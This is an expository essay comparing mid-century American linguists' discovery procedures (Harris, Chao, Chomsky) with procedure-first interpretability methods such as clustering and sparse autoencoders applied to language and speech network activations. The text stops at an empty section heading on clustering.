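# Whether procedure-first methods can identify interpretable units in neural network activations

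## Network activations, features and discovery procedures

Interpretability research studies what the internal states of trained neural networks represent and how the networks get from input to output. A large language model computes many millions of numbers for a single page of text, too many to interpret one at a time, so an analyst has to choose some of them, or some combinations of them, as units of analysis. One way to get units is to settle on a mechanical procedure, run it on the network's internal states and accept whatever it produces. American linguists tried this approach on human speech in the 1940s and 1950s, and their disagreement over whether it could work raised many of the problems that interpretability researchers now face.

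*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists some of the candidate units an analyst must choose from before starting: attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another), individual neurons, directions, and circuits (groups of components that do one job together). According to the paper, an analysis that starts from a wrong assumption about the basic units is "doomed".

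### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information to each token's list from the lists of the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list on its own. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

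An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer for one token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and each activation contains 768 numbers. A sentence of ten tokens therefore gives 120 activations, or 92,160 numbers. The same word gets a different activation in each context because the attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings".

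A list of 768 numbers also fixes a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from this picture. A neuron is one place in the list. (Strictly, many researchers keep the word for places inside the feed-forward step, where the network applies a simple function to each number separately.) A direction is an arrow in the space, which can point along one neuron or slantwise across many. To read how strongly an activation x points along a direction v of length 1, one multiplies the two lists place by place and adds up the results:

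x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

In a three-dimensional space, the activation (2, 1, 0) has strength 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (2, −1.5, 0) has strength 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 along the same direction. The first neuron's value is 2 in both cases, so the two activations can't be distinguished by that neuron alone.

Studying single neurons is sometimes informative. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes a machine translation case where changing one neuron's activation switches a Spanish translation from feminine to masculine. But the information in a network need not line up with individual neurons, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that examining neurons one by one does not help when it doesn't. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by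 letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For these reasons, most recent work looks for directions in activation space.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Spanish" or "this noun is plural". In practice, researchers usually work with a direction in activation space associated with a property that people can interpret and the model uses.

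That definition requires a direction to be both readable to a person and useful to the model. To test readability, a researcher collects the inputs on which the direction is strongly active and checks whether a person can name what they have in common. To test usefulness, the researcher changes activations along the direction and checks whether the output changes in the way expected from that name. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a network might encode the length of each word in a direction that a person could easily read but no later layer uses. It might also depend heavily on a statistical mixture of contexts that no human language has a word for.

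A procedure that runs only on stored activations cannot check its output against human concepts or the network's own workings. It groups or decomposes vectors by a rule about vectors, so its output will be both readable and useful only if the geometry of the activations happens to match both. The linguists who studied speech also had to decide whether to expect such a coincidence.

### Harris's procedure for English

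Zellig Harris (1909–1992) wanted to describe a language from a record of what people say in it, using only facts about which parts occur next to which. *Distributional Structure* (1954) defines the two terms this approach depends on. An element's environment is the arrangement of other elements with which it occurs to make an utterance, and its distribution is the sum of all its environments.

The analyst first cuts the stream of speech into segments. These cuts can be "arbitrary if need be", because the distribution of segments cannot be described until there are segments. At this stage every segment is unique, since no two share exactly the same environment. The analyst then groups segments that count as repetitions of one another, and for this Harris used a listening test. One native speaker says several short utterances that differ only in the segment being tested, and another tries to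 guess which is which. If the listener cannot tell two utterances apart, their segments go into one group.

The analyst can then compare the environments in which sounds occur. In English, the p of "pat" comes with a puff of air, called aspiration, and the p of "spat" does not. A linguist who lists where each sound occurs finds the aspirated p at the start of words and stressed syllables, and the plain p after s. No two English words differ only in which p they have, so the two sounds never contrast, and the linguist groups them as one phoneme, /p/. The sounds p and b do contrast, since "pat" and "bat" are different words, so they count as two phonemes.

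In Hindi, aspirated and plain p also distinguish words, as in *pal* ("moment") and *phal* ("fruit"). Their grouping as one phoneme is a fact about English, and measuring the sounds alone would not reveal it. A phoneme can also cover quite different sounds. EncycloReader's entry on the phoneme describes the American English t as usually a catch in the throat in "cat", a flap of the tongue in "dating", a plain t in "stick" and an aspirated one in "tie", all of which American speakers hear as the same t.

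The rule that sounds which never contrast belong to the same phoneme gives the wrong result for English h and ng. H occurs only at the start of a syllable, as in "hat", and ng only at the end, as in "sing". Since they never occur in the same position, no two words can differ only in having one instead of the other, and the rule makes them a single phoneme. Linguists do not accept this, and usually add a second condition that the members of a phoneme must also sound alike. The analyst has to supply that condition and decide how much alike is enough, because the distribution of the sounds doesn't provide either.

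Harris saw that such a condition depends on what the description is for. He wrote that if it is meant to describe how people speak, linguists will accept only structures with a fairly simple relation to the phonetic facts, but that for another purpose, such as transmitting messages, phonetic complexity may not be a serious objection. An engineer designing a code for English could use one symbol for both h and ng without losing information.

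### From sounds to words

Harris extended the method to morphemes, the smallest parts of words that recur as independent pieces. "Person" and "persist" both begin with *per*, but he counted one morpheme in "person" and two in "persist". Distribution is a better guide here than the meanings of the parts, which do not settle how many parts each word has. "Persist" belongs to a network of words that swap parts with one another ("consist", "resist", "pertain", "contain", "retain"), but "person" does not.

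Harris acknowledged that this criterion can test a proposed division but does not by itself produce one. To find divisions, he offered something closer to an algorithm. The analyst takes an utterance, collects many others that begin with the same phoneme, and counts how many different phonemes come next. They then repeat this with the first two phonemes, the first three, and so on, and put a tentative boundary wherever the count peaks. The method also works roughly with spelling. Almost nothing but k can follow "quic". Many letters can follow "quick", since the word can take several endings or stop and let any other word begin. After "quickl" the number drops again, since y is the usual next letter and only a few others are possible, as in "quicklime" or "quick look". The count therefore peaks after "quick", where the morpheme ends. Harris claimed that this procedure finds most if not all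 of the boundaries, with further operations to correct the result.

Harris used substitution to classify whole words. *The transformations of transformations* (Lin, 2000) describes the procedure he published in 1946: if A and B can both fill the frame C _ D and the result still occurs in the language, then A and B belong to the same class. "Where did the child go?" and "Where did the young boy go?" are both English, so "child" and "young boy" belong together. By repeating this step, Harris found a class N of words that occur before the plural *-s* and after "the", a class V of words that occur before *-ing*, and equations such as AN = N, which states that an adjective with a noun behaves like a noun. He intended to derive sentence structure with the same operation that yielded phonemes.

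Distribution does not sort the elements of a language into clean classes. The ending *-ness* attaches to many words and *-hood* to only a few, and not every adjective occurs with every noun. Harris accepted that a purely distributional account must either leave out many such details or become extremely complicated. He answered that independence comes in degrees, which an analyst can measure. This is sensible, but someone must still choose where a class stops.

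### More than one answer

The linguist Yuen Ren Chao argued that a procedure need not lead to one set of phonemes, even if every step runs as planned. In *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (1934), he held that rival phonemic analyses of the same sounds can coexist, each with its own advantages.

Linguists can analyze the vowels of "beat" and "bit" in several ways. They can treat them as two different vowels, as one vowel that is long in "beat" and short in "bit", or as the same vowel with a glide like the y of "yes" added in "beat". All three analyses distinguish every pair of words that English speakers distinguish. Even the p of "spat" is less settled than it looked. English has no contrast between p and b after s, and the plain p in that position sounds a good deal like a b, so an analyst could group it with the b of "bat" without breaking the rule about contrast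 or the rule about similarity.

Harris cited Chao but saw "no harm in all this non-uniqueness", because one can translate each system into the others, provided that any special conditions are explicit and measurable. That is true of some rival analyses. *The Theory of Phonemic Analysis* (Peterson and Fillmore, 1961) distinguishes trivial differences, where a function maps one set of symbols onto the other, from cases where the linguists began with different theories. Translation also helps only a reader who wants a record of the corpus. It does not show which of the three vowel systems an English speaker's brain uses.

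Fred Householder gave the two sides of this difference in attitude lasting names in his 1952 review of Harris's book *Methods in Structural Linguistics*. "God's truth" linguists believe that a language has a structure for them to find, while "hocus-pocus" linguists believe that it is a mass of data on which the analyst imposes whatever arrangement is convenient. The labels were partly a joke, and Harris does not fit well under either. He distinguished whether the structure exists in the language from whether it exists in the speakers. He thought it exists in the language as much as any scientific structure holds of the data it describes. Whether it exists in speakers is a factual question that distributional work does not directly investigate, and answering it requires outside evidence such as association tests or newly coined words.

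He was careful about how much even a new word proves. A linguist who had seen "periodic" beside "periodicity" and "simplicity" might have predicted "analyticity" before logicians began to use it. The prediction would have been right, but it would not have shown that speakers already had the pattern in their heads, since the habit could have formed when somebody needed the word. An analysis can fit the data and predict new data without showing what the system that produced them contains.

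Not everyone accepts that linguists can choose freely among analyses. *From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (2017) traces Chao's conclusion to the assumption that linguists have no common criteria for comparing solutions. It then proposes some, including rhyme, gaps in the set of possible syllables, economy in the number of phonemes, and phonetic fit, and uses them to find the best of four analyses of Chengdu Chinese. This is a good reply to the view that any analysis will do, but the linguist is now comparing finished analyses against a standard instead of relying on a procedure to produce the answer.

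### Chomsky's three procedures

Noam Chomsky recommended that change of activity to the whole field. According to Bach, in *Structural Linguistics and the Philosophy of Science* (1965), American linguistics seemed in 1957 to have reached a plateau where linguists could pause with some pride in their achievements. That same year, in *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky asked what linguists may reasonably demand of a theory of language and distinguished three possible demands. Here a corpus is a collection of recorded utterances, and a grammar is a full description of the language, including its phonemes and word classes.

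| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | a corpus | the grammar |
| Decision | a corpus and one grammar | yes or no: is this the best grammar? |
| Evaluation | a corpus and two grammars | the better of the two |

Chomsky held that it is unreasonable to ask for more than an evaluation procedure. He read most of the careful work of the time as an attempt at a discovery procedure, and his examples included Harris, Charles Hockett and a 1953 paper of his own. He also noticed that some linguists delivered less than they promised. Hockett, for example, promised formal methods for working from scratch to a complete description, but supplied a criterion for choosing the more efficient of two descriptions.

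Chomsky did not hold that discovery procedures are impossible in principle, only that practical ones are too much to expect. He pointed out that if the better grammar were simply the shorter one, a discovery procedure would already exist. It would list every possible string of symbols in order of length, test whether each is a grammar for the corpus, and stop at the first that qualifies. Nobody could carry this out, so his definitions all contain the word "practical". His argument therefore depended partly on how much computation was feasible in 1957.

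Chomsky also appealed to the practice of other sciences. A physicist may reach a theory by intuition, guesswork or a hint from earlier work, and other physicists judge it without asking how it was found. Chomsky saw no reason to hold linguists to a stricter standard.

Lin quotes a sharper objection from a later text. One could define a morpheme as any sequence of three phonemes. This definition is formal, completely general and easy to apply, but its results are worthless. So the fact that a mechanical procedure produced an analysis is not evidence that the analysis is right. Someone must first justify the procedure, which for Chomsky meant checking its output against native speakers' judgements in many clear cases. Of the objections, this one matters most for neural networks, because more computing power doesn't help answer it.

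Chomsky's remaining point is about the kind of unit that a procedure can return. If an analyst builds morphemes from phonemes, each morpheme has to be a stretch of sound or a class of such stretches. The past tense is then a /t/ in "walked" and a /d/ in "framed", but no part of "took" can be assigned to it without artificiality. Chomsky therefore gave up the idea that higher units literally consist of lower ones. At the level of morphemes, "took" is *take* + *past*, and a separate rule turns that pair into the sounds we hear. The past-tense morpheme is real on this account, but a method that only cuts and groups will not find it in "took", because there is no piece to cut out. Harris's method was more flexible than this example suggests. He allowed the analyst to split one segment into simultaneous components and to revise the first cut after seeing the distributions. In his analysis of Cherokee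 verb prefixes, a single morpheme meaning "I" appears sometimes as one sound and sometimes as another, but each appearance is still something in the stream of speech.

Chomsky acknowledged in a footnote that partly adequate discovery procedures may give a working linguist valuable hints, or may lead to a small set of grammars that the linguist can then evaluate. But he rejected the idea that a linguistic theory is a manual of useful procedures. He evaluated a grammar by the simplicity of the whole, which he did not yet define. Measures of description length are one later way to make that standard exact.

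### Replies on behalf of discovery procedures

Some linguists think that Chomsky's target was partly imaginary. Nevin, in *The work of Zellig Harris on meaning and information* (1993), contrasts the received picture of Harris, as someone seeking mechanical procedures that would derive a grammar without reference to meaning, with Harris's writings, which show a lifelong concern with the analysis of meaning. The matter is still in dispute. On a linguists' mailing list, Frederick Newmeyer told colleagues who wanted to see discovery procedures taken to an extreme to read anything by Harris, while Garrett, in *discovery procedures vs. diagnostics* (2020), referred them to a dissertation by Ryckman that criticises the label. *Distributional Structure* gives some support to both views. Harris states that distribution suffices to determine the phonemes and morphemes, but he also expects the analyst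 to go back and correct the early steps, and he accepts more than one result. On balance, he seems to have used procedures heavily without believing that they guarantee correct results, which is a more defensible position than the one Chomsky attacked.

Lin defends the procedures themselves as hypotheses about how children learn grammar. Every child gets from a limited sample of speech to the grammar of a language, so some procedure for doing this exists, and linguists should try to find it. Segmentation and classification are reasonable first guesses. Linguists can test a candidate procedure by checking whether it arrives at the grammar that speakers already know. Lin grants that earlier linguists had no such check, since they were looking for the grammar and the procedure at once, and he compares their work to stabbing in the dark.

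Lin's premise that speakers consciously know the rules of their grammar is hard to accept in full, because most people use "too stubborn to talk to" correctly without being able to say what rule they follow. However, the defence requires only reliable judgements about which outputs are right, and native speakers can make many of those.

Computers have carried out part of Harris's programme. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, wrote programs that learn aspects of language from text, to test the claim that children could not learn a grammar without inborn linguistic knowledge. One program sorts the words in unlabelled text into syntactic categories by the contexts in which they occur, and it can handle words that are rare or belong to more than one category. Most of its categories are recognisable, and Clark also lists the erroneous ones. Another program learns rules of sentence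 structure, but it starts from text in which each word is already labelled with its category. Clark used statistical models throughout because real text is full of misspellings, jokes and fragments that would break a method built on strict rules about what can occur where. These results show that distribution holds a good deal of information about word classes and that a machine can extract it. Clark, however, had English grammar to compare the classes with, which is how he could recognise the erroneous ones.

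A more recent talk, *Toward a Discovery Procedure*, suggests that a procedure of Chomsky's strongest kind may now be within reach, but linguists would have to give up the aim of finding the best grammar. That may matter little for an account of how children learn, since a child needs only a grammar that works. It would be a more serious loss for a researcher who wants to know what units a particular network contains.

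### The same choice for neural networks

Interpretability researchers face a version of this choice. A procedure-first method fixes a discovery procedure and defines the units as whatever it returns. Examples are clustering and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A hypothesis-first method starts with a proposed unit and tests whether the network has it. The Spanish translation result supports such a hypothesis, that one neuron carries grammatical gender, which researchers test by changing the neuron and reading the translation. It doesn't matter how they came to suspect that neuron, just as Chomsky thought it didn't matter how linguists arrived at a grammar. The weakness of hypothesis-first methods is that researchers find only what they think to look for, and a network may well use properties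 nobody has thought of.

*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) applies a procedure-first method to a subject close to Harris's own. It searches a language model's activity for recurring patterns, called chunks, without using labels. It then compares them with parts of speech by finding the chunk that correlates most strongly with each part of speech at each layer. Some chunks respond only to one category, such as possessive nouns, and many others correlate strongly with a category. The match is best in the earlier layers and persists into the later ones. Commas and adjectives also produce similar activations in the early layers, which then diverge. The paper presents the chunks as candidates for interpretation, which is appropriate because picking the best match out of many chunks will produce some respectable correlations whatever the chunks are. A correlation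 with adjectives also does not show that the model uses the chunk to handle adjectives.

Linguists studying speech had advantages that researchers studying activations lack. Harris's procedure relied on a native speaker's judgment, as well as the recording, to decide whether two segments counted as the same. Stored activations include no such judgment. The network's later layers could serve the same purpose, but only if the researcher intervenes on the activations and observes the output, which goes beyond the original data. Otherwise, procedures rely on how close activations are to each other. Closeness can mislead, since the same small difference between aspirated and unaspirated p distinguishes words in Hindi but not in English. Researchers also have no grammar of the network to check their results against, except in small artificial cases where they built in the features themselves.

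Such a procedure can succeed on activations only if they contain parts that recur and the distances between vectors track differences that affect what the network does. The units must also have a form that the procedure can return, which the units in "took" did not. If several sets of units fit the activations equally well, as three vowel systems fit "beat" and "bit", the choice between them must rest on something other than the procedure.

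## How activations are cut into pieces before grouping

Harris had to cut speech into segments before he could describe their distribution. Researchers who work with stored activations must likewise decide which numbers belong together as one piece before they start grouping, since grouping can only sort the pieces it is given. They may not notice this choice, because the software that recorded the activations has usually determined part of it.

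### Along the input, along the layers and within the vector

The activations for one text form a three-dimensional array, with one dimension each for the tokens, the layers and the numbers in each vector. A researcher can cut the array along any of these dimensions.

The cut along the input determines how much of the input each activation represents. In a language model this is normally one token, and the tokenizer, a program that splits text before the network processes it, sets the token boundaries. An uncommon word may be split into several tokens, in which case no single activation represents the whole word. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) reports that most studies using language models to predict how people read also take their units from a tokenizer, or from the conventions of an eye-tracking corpus, and treat them as fixed. For images the usual piece is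 a square patch, and for speech it is a frame of about 20 milliseconds.

Most methods also take one layer at a time, which assumes that a unit sits inside a single layer. If a network carries the same property through six layers, a layer-by-layer analysis will return six units, and the researcher then has to work out that they belong together. (Some dictionaries read several layers at once for this reason.)

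The last cut divides the activation vector itself. A researcher can treat each neuron, or each of a set of directions, as a piece, or can leave the vector whole. Clustering usually leaves it whole and so treats each activation as representing one thing at a time, while a sparse autoencoder treats it as a sum of several things.

### A layer with two neurons

The cut within the vector can spoil an analysis even in a very small network. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores two properties, "this text is Spanish" and "this text is a question". It stores the first along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). If a and b are the strengths of the two properties, the activation is

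a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b)

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish statement | 1 | 1 |
| English question | 1 | −1 |
| Spanish question | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to both properties. Neuron 2 goes up for Spanish and down for questions, so it has the same value for a Spanish question as for an English statement. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The two properties can still be separated exactly, because half the sum of the neurons' values gives a and half their difference gives b.

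Grouping cannot repair this, because Spanish is not isolated whether the two neurons go in one group or in two. The analyst has to go back and cut along different directions, just as Harris allowed himself to revise his first segments. The four activations alone do not show which directions to use, because any two non-parallel directions describe the points without loss. To prefer (1, 1) and (1, −1), the analyst needs a further assumption, for example that the two properties vary independently. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), like many other papers, attributes polysemantic neurons in real layers to superposition, which is harder to undo because no rotation of the axes separates directions that overlap.

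### Clustering frames of speech

Speech is the most literal test of whether a procedure can segment and classify, because Harris worked on speech. A recording has no gaps between phonemes, and linguists already have phoneme inventories to compare the results with. The target is still somewhat artificial because, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* notes, dividing a continuous signal into discrete units idealizes it. In "too", for example, the lips start to round for the vowel while the tongue is still making the t.

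In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used clustering to train a speech network of the same name without transcripts. They first described each frame of audio by 39 numbers that summarize its sound spectrum and how the spectrum is changing. They grouped the frames into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by closeness. They then hid stretches of ten frames and trained the network to predict each hidden frame's cluster from the surrounding speech. After this first round, they clustered the network's layer 6 activations into 500 groups and trained again with the new clusters as targets.

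Researchers often keep the final cluster numbers as units of speech, so a recording becomes a string such as 17, 17, 204, 204, 9. But Hsu and colleagues stress that their training method depends mainly on the clusters' consistency and much less on their quality. The network's later success at speech recognition is therefore poor evidence that the clusters are phonemes.

To check this directly, they lined up the clusters with phoneme labels that a speech recognizer had assigned to each frame. Their phone purity is the share of frames that would get the right label if every cluster stood for its most common phoneme. Cluster purity runs the other way and gives the share of each phoneme's frames that fall into its most common cluster. They also measured how much of the uncertainty about the phoneme disappears once one knows the cluster, a score called phone-normalized mutual information, or PNMI:

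PNMI = 1 − H(phoneme | cluster) / H(phoneme)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. PNMI is 0 if the cluster gives no information about the phoneme and 1 if it fully determines the phoneme. Suppose two phonemes are equally common, and one cluster is 90% the first phoneme and 10% the second, while the other cluster is the reverse. Phone purity is 0.9, but uncertainty about the phoneme falls only from 1 bit to 0.47, so PNMI is 0.53.

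The number of clusters affects all of these scores. If every frame had its own cluster, phone purity would be perfect, but the clusters would be useless. On the sound-spectrum features, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised phone purity slightly, from 0.335 to 0.356, while cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031 because each phoneme was spread over more clusters. Clustering the activations from layer 6 instead made a much larger difference, raising PNMI from between 0.25 and 0.29 to between 0.56 and 0.69. Frames with similar activations are therefore far more likely to share a phoneme than frames with similar sound-spectrum features.

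### Phonemes or something smaller

An average phoneme lasts about 65 milliseconds, according to *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), so a cut every 20 milliseconds divides it into roughly three frames. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT's clusters correspond to events smaller than phonemes, so frames from one phoneme can fall into different clusters. For example, to say p, a speaker closes the lips and then releases them, and HuBERT tends to represent the closure and the release by a sequence of different clusters.

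Labrak et al. (2025) report a more favorable result in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*. They took 250 clusters from WavLM, a network similar to HuBERT, and measured how long each one overlapped in time with each phoneme. Most of the clusters specialized in particular phonemes. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a cluster can belong almost entirely to p while p is still divided among several clusters. Labrak et al. found a good many-to-one match, in which a person can label each cluster with a phoneme afterwards. A discovery procedure for phonemes would also have to group the clusters for p together, the step for which Harris needed a native speaker.

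*DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures both. A system receives ten hours of speech in a language that is new to it and must return a string of units. In the easier track, it may use 256 units, and the scorer assigns each unit to the phoneme it most often accompanies. In the harder track, it may use only one unit per phoneme in the language plus one for silence, and the scorer matches units to phonemes one to one. Poli and colleagues supply the number of phonemes for this track because even linguists find it hard to say how many a language has.

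The main score is the phone error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number the speaker produced. It can exceed 100% when a system adds many extra phonemes. The best of the starting systems, which uses a newer network called SpidR, averaged 62% on six test languages with 256 units. The best result for HuBERT was 98%. In the one-to-one track, every system had an error rate above 100%. These are baselines, and the reference labels were generated automatically, so the figures may improve quickly. The systems are still far from producing an inventory that a field linguist could use.

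Most of the errors are in segmentation. After training on the new language, 69% of the best network's errors were insertions and 28% were substitutions of one phoneme for another. If one frame in the middle of a long vowel falls into a cluster that belongs to another sound, the system outputs three phonemes where the speaker made one. Poli and colleagues suggest smoothing the units over neighboring frames. But *Spoken Language Modeling with Duration-Penalized Self-Supervised Units* (2025) found that units lengthened by a penalty on rapid changes depended more on context and were substantially worse at distinguishing phonemes.

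### Context inside a single frame

Part of the difficulty is that a network mixes information from neighboring sounds into each frame. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. They took the frame at the center of each sound and subtracted the average activation for voiceless sounds from the average for voiced ones. This gave them a direction for voicing, the vocal cord vibration that distinguishes b from p. They then computed two more directions from the same frames, one based on whether the previous sound was voiced and the other on whether the next sound was.

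The directions for different positions are nearly at right angles, so one frame can represent both "this sound is voiced" and "the previous sound is voiced" separately. In WavLM, as the frames move from one sound to the next, the evidence that the current sound is voiced overtakes the evidence that the next one is voiced at the boundary that human annotators had marked. The boundaries can therefore be read from the vector, but along particular directions.

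Clustering whole frames compares everything in each vector, including information about neighboring sounds. Two frames of the sound p may therefore end up in different clusters because different vowels follow them. This is probably one reason the units depend so much on context, although Choi and colleagues did not test it by clustering. They also used phonetic labels to compute every direction, so their result shows that the structure exists but not that a procedure that starts without labels can find it.

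Speech units can also come from a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a string of tokens from which another network can reconstruct it. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examined one such codec, Mimi. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that two test sentences shared, the mix of tokens differed significantly between the sentences. The tokens reflected how the speaker pronounced each phoneme in that place, much as a phonetician making a detailed transcription would write the p's in "pat" and "spat" differently. Keeping these differences helps a codec reproduce the recording, so Harris's remark that the right description depends on its purpose applies here too.

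The networks also contain units larger than phonemes. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* removed information about individual phonemes and short phoneme sequences from the later layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and could still predict which word a speaker was saying. A researcher who cuts activations from those layers into phoneme-sized pieces might therefore miss the larger units.

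### Sparse autoencoders on speech networks

Aparin and colleagues still split activations by frame and by layer, but they changed how each vector is divided. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition network. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 6,144 entries, called latents, and describes a frame with about 50 of them, whereas clustering would assign the frame a single cluster number.

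To test for phonemes, they labeled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the latent was active. A new frame counted as correct if at least one of its active latents had the right label. The last layer scored 0.92 in Whisper and 0.89 in HuBERT. These scores are much higher than those for clusters, but the test is also much more lenient, because a frame with dozens of active latents has dozens of chances to include the right label and the test doesn't penalize wrong labels.

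To test how cleanly the dictionary separates sounds, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of people saying the names of letters and deleted latents in order of how well they distinguished "A". "A" became almost unrecognizable after they had deleted 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, while the other vowels remained recognizable until they had deleted more than 27%. The dictionary therefore partly separates the vowels, but information about one vowel is spread over hundreds of latents. Other latents match something people can easily name, such as laughter, and in layer 11 of HuBERT one latent marks the start of speech and another the end.

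They also trained HuBERT's dictionaries twice from different random starting points. They counted a latent as recovered if a latent in the second dictionary was active on largely the same inputs. They compared each layer with a later one in the same way.

| HuBERT layer | Recovered in a second run | Recovered in the next layer listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 4% |
| 7 | 48% | 7% |
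| 10 | 70% | 24% |
| 12 | 51% | – |

According to the paper's summary, over half of the latents are consistent across runs, but this is true for only two of these five layers. In layer 1, even a second run on the same activations recovers only 7% of the latents, so most of the mismatch between early layers in the last column could come from the procedure rather than from HuBERT replacing its features every few layers.

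The latents can nevertheless be useful for controlling a network. Whisper sometimes transcribes speech when the audio contains only noise. By adjusting 100 latents, Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of these false detections from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment raised the word error rate on real speech to 98%.

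### Boundaries from prediction errors

All of these methods use a fixed cut along the input. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, showed how a network's prediction error could indicate where to cut. He used a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in as memory. He strung together words from a 15-word vocabulary without spaces, replaced each letter with a random five-bit code, and trained the network to predict the next letter. Its error fell over the course of a word and rose again at the end, where the next letter could begin any of several words.

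Elman's method closely resembles the count Harris used to divide "quick" from what follows, but it uses a trained predictor's error instead of the number of possible continuations. The error only suggests where boundaries are, and someone still has to decide how high a peak must be to count as a boundary. If the vocabulary contains both "the" and "they", uncertainty rises after the "e" in both, although only "the" ends there. There may be no peak between two words that nearly always occur together. Elman's peaks also divide the text rather than the network's activations, although he separately clustered the internal states of a network trained on whole words.

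More recent systems look for boundaries in the activations of speech networks, for example by cutting wherever neighboring frames differ sharply. *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* (2025) distinguishes bottom-up methods, which fix the boundaries first and then cluster the segments, from top-down methods, in which the clusters can change the boundaries. A top-down method automates what Harris did when he revised his first cuts based on the distributions.

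Grouping can produce errors even when the boundaries are correct. In *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025) gave their systems the true word boundaries and the true number of different words in 5.4 hours of English speech, so the systems only had to group the segments. The best system reached a purity of 89.6%, meaning that about one segment in ten was in a cluster where another word was more common.

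To find out why, they started k-means from the correct grouping. Purity fell from 100% to 81.5%, because many segments were closer to the center of another word's cluster than to their own. This shows that a procedure based on closeness can move away from the right answer even when it starts there. When they instead gave all instances of a word nearly identical vectors, the same algorithm grouped them perfectly. This second result is less informative, since any sensible method will group near-copies.

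### Segments of images

Researchers can also cut up images before looking at any activations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced a method called ACE that does this. ACE takes a set of pictures from one class, such as basketball games, and uses an ordinary image-segmentation program to divide each picture into regions of similar color and texture. It repeats this at several scales to capture both small patches of texture and whole objects. It enlarges each region to the size of a full picture, passes it through an image classifier, and records the activation at one layer. It then clusters these activations and discards regions that fit badly. Finally, it measures how much moving an activation toward each cluster would raise the classifier's score for the class.

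For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more to the classifier than the ball, a useful finding that few people would have thought to test for. But the segmentation program can only return connected regions of a picture, so a property such as "several people facing the same way" will not appear as a unit. The activations also come from pieces enlarged to fill the frame, not from images of a whole game. A jersey shown this way is an unusual input, and the network may represent it differently when it appears on a player.

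### Recurring chunks in LLaMA-3

*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* comes closest to applying segmentation and classification to the activations themselves, but its methods cut up the activations in quite different ways. The first method, for small recurrent networks, clusters each neuron's values separately and writes the network's state at each moment as a string of cluster numbers. It then repeatedly joins the pairs of strings that most often occur next to each other and adds each joined pair to its vocabulary, much as many tokenizers build up words from letters.

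In networks that had learned to predict letter sequences containing the word ABCD, this method produced recurring patterns that matched the input. When the researchers forced a network into the state for a different letter, it predicted the letter that normally follows that state. They also trained a network on sequences in which AB appeared both alone and inside ABCD. The trained network passed through more distinct states than an untrained one, which it needed because C follows AB only inside ABCD. As in speech, the same piece of input produces different activations when its context matters for prediction.

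Because this method cuts by neuron, it would have trouble with the two-neuron layer described earlier. The four inputs would become the strings (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The string for a Spanish question has no number in common with those for a Spanish statement or an English question, but it shares one with the string for an English statement. The method could therefore distinguish all four states, but it would not find the two properties that make them up.

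Each activation in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model released by Meta, has 4,096 numbers, which is too many for this approach, so the researchers used two other methods. In one, they chose a word such as "cheese", averaged the activations at all its occurrences, and kept the neurons whose values stayed close to the average. When they set those neurons to the "cheese" pattern while the model was reading an unrelated prompt, the model tended to write about cheese. Setting the neurons to zero could make it avoid the word, even when the prompt invited its use.

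The other method doesn't require anyone to choose words in advance. It learns a dictionary of 2,000 vectors for each layer from the model's activations on Jane Austen's *Emma*, adjusting them so that every activation points in nearly the same direction as one of the vectors. Each chunk covers exactly one token, so the tokenizer does the segmentation and the method only classifies the resulting pieces. The paper leaves chunks that span several tokens to future work. Its evidence that chunks affect what LLaMA-3 writes comes from the averaging method, for which a person chose the words. For the chunks in the learned dictionary, the paper reports correlations with parts of speech but no interventions.

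## Grouping activations by clustering

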